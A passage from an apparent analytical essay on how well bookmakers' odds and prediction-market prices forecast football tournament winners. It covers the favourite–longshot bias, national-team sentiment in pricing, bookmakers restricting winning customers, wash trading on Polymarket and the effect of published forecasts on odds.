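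The market also benefited from being more confident in the favourites than the models were. It gave its favourites a 68% chance on average, while the models gave the same teams 63% before discussion and 64% after. The market's prices implied about 30 wins for these teams in the 44 events, with a standard deviation of 3, and they won 35. In a year with more upsets, the models' lower probabilities could have put them ahead.

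Gemini's independent forecasts were more accurate than the discussion groups' and could not be distinguished from the market's. But nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini would be the best of the three, since it was the weakest in two of the paper's other experiments.

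## Where winning odds mislead

Ten tournaments are too few to reveal a moderate bias in winning odds. The evidence on bias comes mostly from match odds and prediction markets, where researchers have thousands of results, and applying it to tournament winners takes some care.

### Overpriced outsiders

Hegarty and Whelan measured the favourite–longshot bias in 84,230 matches from 22 European leagues between 2011 and 2022. For both match-result and Asian handicap bets on these matches, they grouped the bets by estimated chance of winning and calculated the average loss from equal stakes. If Manchester City have a two-goal Asian handicap against Everton, for example, a bet on Everton pays out even if they lose by one goal, and bookmakers refund all handicap bets if City win by exactly two.

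| Estimated chance of winning the bet | Average loss, match result | Average loss, Asian handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 17% | no comparable bets |
| 26% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| 48% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| 63% | 2% | no comparable bets |

On match results, outsiders were by far the worst value. On handicaps, they were slightly better value than favourites.

The losses also grow faster as the odds get longer. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets*, cites several studies that found the same pattern in racing bets, including fixed-odds bets in the UK. Most teams at a World Cup have much longer odds than the outsiders in the table, so their prices could be less accurate than any Hegarty and Whelan measured.

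*Integrity at Stake* (2026) cites a suggestion by Newall and Cortis that the direction of the bias depends on how many outcomes there are and how likely the favourite is to win. A tournament-winner market with 48 teams and a 17% favourite differs from the market on a single match in both respects.

### Why outsiders are overpriced

The oldest explanations are that some customers may accept poor odds on long shots because they enjoy a small chance of a large win, and others because they overestimate that chance. Both explanations suit pool betting, where the winners share everyone's stakes and the payouts depend directly on how much is bet on each outcome. Bookmakers, however, set their own odds. If one firm quoted poor odds on Panama because people who like long shots would accept them, a rival could win those customers with slightly better odds. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement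 and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, therefore argue that customers' tastes should not affect the odds in a fully competitive market. They also doubt that Shin's insiders, who know the winner in advance, are common in high-profile sports.

One explanation for bookmakers' larger margin on outsiders is that customers disagree about the teams' chances and bookmakers face little competition. Suppose a favourite has a 70% chance of winning, and customers' estimates range evenly from 60% to 80%. The fair odds are 1.43 on the favourite and 3.33 on the outsider, and at those odds half the customers would back each team. If the bookmaker cuts both odds by 10%, only 11% of customers would still back the favourite, but 33% would still back the outsider. Because the outsider's backers are less sensitive to the odds, the bookmaker can take a larger margin from them.

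The model also gives the most profitable odds. If p is the true chance, customers' estimates range evenly from p − σ to p + σ, and the bookmaker's costs are a share μ of stakes, the average return on a bet of 1 is:

p × quoted odds = √[(1 − μ) × p/(p + σ)]

Hegarty and Whelan use μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.06. With these values, a €1 bet with a 63% chance of winning returns 95 cents on average, and one with a 10% chance returns 78 cents.

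Two findings support this explanation over a simple taste for risk. In the model, draws are often better value than wins with similar odds, because people who disagree about which team will win can still agree on the chance of a draw. In the match data, bets on draws returned about 2.5 cents more per euro than bets on similarly likely home wins. Asian handicap bets vary widely in risk, but the riskier ones were not worse value. The model predicts no bias in that market because firms with low margins dominate it and compete on price. *Market structure and prices in online betting markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2026) makes the same argument with a larger sample.

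The comparison does not isolate the effect of competition, because the two markets also attract different customers. Whelan shows that disagreement can produce the bias even in a competitive market if bookmakers dislike risk. That could easily apply to winning odds, since a single large bet on a team at odds of 1001 could lose a bookmaker a lot of money.

In a winner market, the model's prediction depends on how much people disagree about each team. Nobody can think a team has a negative chance, so the disagreement σ cannot exceed the team's chance p. At that limit a bet loses 30%, the largest possible loss with the same costs. If σ is the same proportion of p for every team, all bets are equally bad value and there is no bias. Outsiders are overpriced only if people disagree about them more, relative to their chances. Bookmakers disagreed much more about Honduras than about Brazil in 2014,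 which suggests that customers might too.

### What 30 outsiders take from the favourites

Suppose a 48-team World Cup has a booksum of 1.15, with odds of 5.5 on the favourite and 250 on each of 30 outsiders. The outsiders' raw implied probabilities add up to 12%. Proportional scaling reduces this total to 10.4% and gives the favourite 15.8%.

If the 30 outsiders' true chances are only half of what scaling gives them, 5.2 percentage points should go to the other 18 teams. Sharing these points in proportion to those teams' chances raises the favourite's chance to 16.7%. Even if no outsider could win, it would rise to only 17.7%.

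Halving the outsiders' chances is already a strong assumption, because it implies that a €1 bet on one of them returns 43 cents on average, compared with 83 cents for the longest odds in Hegarty and Whelan's table. The bias therefore has little effect on forecasts about the favourites but could make an outsider's probability twice as high as it should be.

The effect on a benchmark's log loss is also small, an increase of about 0.017 per tournament on average. If one of the 18 stronger teams wins, the log loss of the uncorrected odds is about 0.06 higher than that of the true probabilities. If an outsider wins, it is 0.69 lower, because the odds imply twice that team's true chance. A margin correction that lowers outsiders' probabilities more than those of stronger teams can reduce this error.

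### Betting on one's own country

Supporters can distort odds in either direction. If they overrate their team, a domestic bookmaker can shorten the team's odds and still attract bets. But supporters may also refuse to bet against their team, and if its odds are too short, they don't bet at all. A bookmaker might then earn more by offering longer odds on their team, as Braun and Kvasnicka (2013) show in *National Sentiment and Economic Behavior*.

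To measure the effect, Braun and Kvasnicka collected odds on 218 qualifying matches for Euro 2008 from one bookmaker in each of 12 countries. They compared each bookmaker's odds on its own national team with the odds from bookmakers in countries not involved in the match. For eight of the countries, the table shows how many percentage points the domestic bookmaker added to its own team's chance of winning. The standard errors are between 1.0 and 1.3 points.

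| Bookmaker's country | Home matches | Away matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | +5.1 | +3.5 |
| Denmark | +4.8 | +4.0 |
| Italy | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Spain | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Germany | −1.1 | +1.0 |
| England | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| France | −2.4 | +0.1 |
| Sweden | −3.8 | −3.7 |

Danish customers got poor odds on Denmark, while Swedish customers got generous odds on Sweden. Each figure comes from only four or five matches, so the smaller ones mean little, but Bulgaria, Denmark and Sweden each show the same pattern at home and away.

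These bookmakers also faced unusually little competition. Seven of the 12 were state-run, and the average excess of the booksum over 1 ranged from 10% in Spain to 25% in Sweden. Swedish bettors would have had little reason to accept those odds if they could easily have bet in Spain. Today's consensus forecasts mostly use international online bookmakers, whose customers can compare odds.

Easy comparison of odds may be enough to prevent a bias. *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?* (Flepp, Nüesch and Franck, 2016) studied bets on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. People like to cheer for goals, and more than 80% of the money in an average match was on the higher total. The paper found no resulting bias in returns, which it attributes to the transparency of prices. However, anyone who thought the odds on a high score were too short could bet on a low score.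 In a traditional winner market, anyone who thinks England's odds are too short can bet against England only by backing every other team.

Two other studies suggest that supporters' loyalty affects betting. *Does It Pay to Bet on Your Favourite to Win?* (Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2019) found that England supporters were very reluctant to bet against their team during the 2018 World Cup. *Sentimental Preferences and the Organizational Regime of Betting Markets* (Franck, Verbeek and Nuesch, 2008) examined more than 16,000 English matches and found that bookmakers offered better odds on popular clubs, especially at weekends. A popular team's winning odds could therefore understate or overstate its chances.

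Averaging odds across countries reduces a national bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose England's true chance is 9%, but bookmakers with mainly English customers price the team as if it were 11%. The log-odds average is 9.2% if they make up two of 20 bookmakers and 10.5% if they make up 15. Averaging doesn't correct the odds of a team that is popular everywhere, as Brazil may be. One remedy is to leave out each team's domestic bookmakers when averaging its odds, but this requires knowing where each firm's customers live.

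### Profit and restricted customers

A bookmaker might also distort its odds deliberately. According to an influential theory by the economist Steven Levitt, bookmakers profit from predictable mistakes by their customers instead of trying to balance the bets on each side. Dmochowski (2026), in *The profit-bias identity in sports betting*, works out when this pays. For a bet with two sides and equal odds, if the way people bet is unrelated to the result, the bookmaker's expected profit per unit staked is:

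profit = (1 − φ)/2 + 2 × (1 + φ) × shading × lean

Here φ is the net winnings on a successful bet of 1. Shading is how far the bookmaker's price overstates one side's chance, and lean is how far that side's share of the stakes exceeds half. At the standard American price, φ is 0.909 and the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of stakes without shading. If 70% of the money were on one side and the bookmaker overstated that side's chance by two percentage points, its profit would rise by about 1.5% of stakes, an increase of about a third.

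Dmochowski tested whether customers' preferences distorted the odds in 1,139 Major League Baseball games. Customers strongly preferred favourites, but he detected no matching distortion, and the bookmaker's profit was about what its ordinary margin would produce. The bookmaker apparently did not act on its incentive to distort the odds. This result may not apply to winner markets, where customers' preferences could be stronger and margins leave more room for distortion.

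When odds are wrong, bets from informed customers should correct them. But online bookmakers, unlike betting shops, know who their customers are and can limit their stakes or close their accounts. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, report facing such restrictions themselves. They used the average odds from up to 32 bookmakers to estimate each result's chance, then looked for any bookmaker offering much better odds. For example, average odds of 2.50 gave a raw implied probability of 40%. They subtracted five percentage points, mainly to allow for the margin, and bet if a bookmaker offered more than 1/0.35, or 2.86.

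In simulations with closing odds from 2005 to 2015, the strategy returned 3.5% on 56,435 bets. The researchers had chosen the five-point adjustment using the same data, but the strategy also returned 9.9% on 6,994 simulated bets in a later period. With real money, they made $957.50 on 265 bets, a return of 8.5%. Within a few months, bookmakers began restricting the researchers' accounts, in one case limiting a stake to $1.25, and the researchers stopped betting. The real-money profit could have been luck, since even combined with 407 practice bets, the results were not significantly better than random betting (p = 0.089).

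Odds can therefore stay wrong because the people who could correct them are not allowed to bet much. But Kaunitz and colleagues' strategy worked by trusting the average odds and betting against bookmakers that departed from them, so its success is evidence for relying on the consensus rather than on any one bookmaker. Some of the outlying odds may not have been forecasts. Hegarty and Whelan note that bookmakers sometimes offer generous odds on a match to attract new customers, usually with a limit on stakes.

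Average match odds are also close to calibrated in the sense that a result happens about one percentage point more often for each one-point rise in its implied probability. Kaunitz and colleagues compared raw implied probabilities with results in 479,440 matches and fitted a straight line for each type of result. The slopes were 1.003 for home wins, 1.081 for draws and 1.012 for away wins.

However, a slope near 1 does not rule out the favourite–longshot bias. The line for away wins also subtracts 3.7 percentage points from every probability, which affects outsiders much more than strong favourites. An away team with a raw implied probability of 60% would win 57% of the time, so a €1 bet on it would return 95 cents on average. One at 10% would win 6.4% of the time and return 64 cents. The line cannot apply to winning odds, because it would give 16 of the 24 teams at Euro 2016 a negative chance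 of winning.

Other evidence on bookmakers' accuracy is favourable. Gross and Rebeggiani (2018), in *Chance or Ability?*, analysed closing odds from 14 online bookmakers and judged the market surprisingly close to efficient, despite taxes and limits on competition. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, notes that bookmakers priced matches in empty stadiums very well during the Covid pandemic, despite having almost no past data on them. This offers some reassurance about tournaments with a new format, such as the 48-team World Cup.

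### Weeks of waiting and wide margins

Wide margins stop small errors from attracting informed bets. In the 48-team example, the favourite's odds of 5.5 correspond to a 15.8% chance after scaling. A customer profits by backing the team only if its true chance exceeds 18.2%, so the bookmaker could underrate it by more than two percentage points without losing money on the bet. If the bookmaker overrates the team, customers can't bet against it directly. Margins on match odds are less than half as large, so customers can exploit similar errors more easily.

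The delay before a winning bet pays out is a smaller problem for ordinary customers. Someone who bet on France on 20 May 2018 had to wait 56 days for the final. At 4% annual interest, the wait costs about 0.6% of the stake, much less than a 15% margin.

Lost interest matters much more to someone betting against an outsider, which is possible on an exchange or prediction market. Suppose a team has a 0.1% chance of winning, and a contract that pays a dollar if it wins costs 0.4 cents. A trader betting against the team puts up 99.6 cents and expects to gain 0.3 cents. That is a return of 0.3% over eight weeks, half of what the money would earn in interest, so the trader has no reason to correct the price even though it is four times too high.

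Some platforms solve this by letting traders use the same money as security for several bets. At most one of the 30 teams can win, so a trader who bets against all of them needs to put up only 88 cents instead of $29.88. The expected gain is still 9 cents, now a return of 10%. If outsiders were overpriced mainly because betting against them ties up money, this arrangement should remove most of the overpricing.

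The date of the odds also matters, since forecasters often collect winning odds weeks before a tournament. Prices from just before the opening match would be the closest equivalent to closing odds. Earlier prices may also be more biased, but the evidence comes from a very different market. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) finds that outsiders are slightly overpriced when the result is far off, and that this error fades as information arrives. In the last 12 hours, however, favourites become much more overpriced. A tournament winner market changes differently because teams are eliminated one round at a time.

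### Cheaper markets with their own distortions

Exchanges and prediction markets avoid several of these problems. Their margins can be near 1%, and customers can bet against a team as easily as for it.

Prediction markets also show the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculated the return on each purchase if the buyer had held the contract until the result was known. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while those at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. Polymarket has no bookmaker setting the odds, so a bookmaker's market power cannot be the only cause of the bias.

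The size of the bias depends heavily on how the results are averaged. The figure of 19.3 cents gives the most weight to the contracts that attracted the most money, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Cheap contracts lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract had equal weight. They gained 4.1 cents when the researchers grouped related contracts into events, such as those on all the candidates in one election, and gave each event equal weight.

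Sports was the clearest exception to the bias, with cheap contracts making money on average. But across the whole platform, outsiders tended to do worse in events with many contracts, and a World Cup winner market has dozens. Half of the sports events had three contracts or fewer, so the sports average may be a poor guide to a market with 48 teams.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested possible causes of the losses on cheap contracts. The losses were no smaller where traders could use the same money as security for several bets, which is evidence against the cost of tying up money as a simple explanation. Experienced traders also lost money on these contracts, as did people trading in markets without reported fees.

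A large trading volume doesn't prove that a price is good either. Some people trade with themselves to make a market look busier, which is called wash trading. To reduce its influence, the researchers excluded buyers who traded mostly with a few other accounts. These buyers were 17.7% of all accounts but made only 3.9% of purchases by value. A market can also be busy overall while few people trade the weakest teams. A forecaster who uses these prices should therefore check how much money people are offering to trade on each team, and at what prices.

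### What a price leaves out

Winning odds don't show the reasons behind them. Before the 2026 World Cup, many bookmakers ranked Germany seventh, while the hybrid model ranked it fourth. The bookmakers might have doubted the players, expected a difficult route to the final or seen little demand for bets on Germany. Someone trying to improve the model would need to respond differently to each reason, but the odds would be the same.

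Winning odds don't show how uncertain the estimate is. For example, two teams can both have a 10% chance of winning the tournament when one is a settled side whose strength everyone knows and the other depends on an injured striker. The second team has a 16% chance if he recovers and a 4% chance if he doesn't, with both equally likely. Their fair odds are identical, but the second team's chance will change sharply when news of his fitness comes out. Disagreement between bookmakers doesn't reliably measure this uncertainty, because they can all be unsure about the striker and still quote the same odds.

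Published forecasts can also move the odds they are compared with. Suppose the market gives a team a 10% chance and a statistician publishes a forecast of 15%. Readers bet on the team, and the market moves to 13%. If the team wins, the statistician's log loss is 0.41 lower than that of the original odds but only 0.14 lower than that of the new ones. About two-thirds of the forecast's advantage has disappeared because people found it convincing. A bad forecast can make the odds worse if enough people follow it, and it then looks better by comparison.

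It is hard to tell how often bettors rely on published forecasts. On 13 May, Opta gave Spain a 17% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, and Polymarket's price 12 days later was also 17%. Traders might have used Opta's forecast, or Opta and the traders might have drawn on the same results and squad news. Hybrid models can make the influence circular, since they use bookmakers' odds to produce forecasts that bettors can then use.

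A forecaster can limit the problem of traders reacting to a published forecast by saving the odds from just before publication as well as those from just before the first match. The earlier odds cannot reflect the new forecast, although they may reflect older ones. The later odds are a harder test because they include more news. If the odds move towards the forecast between the two dates, that is weak evidence in its favour, since the forecast may have influenced them.
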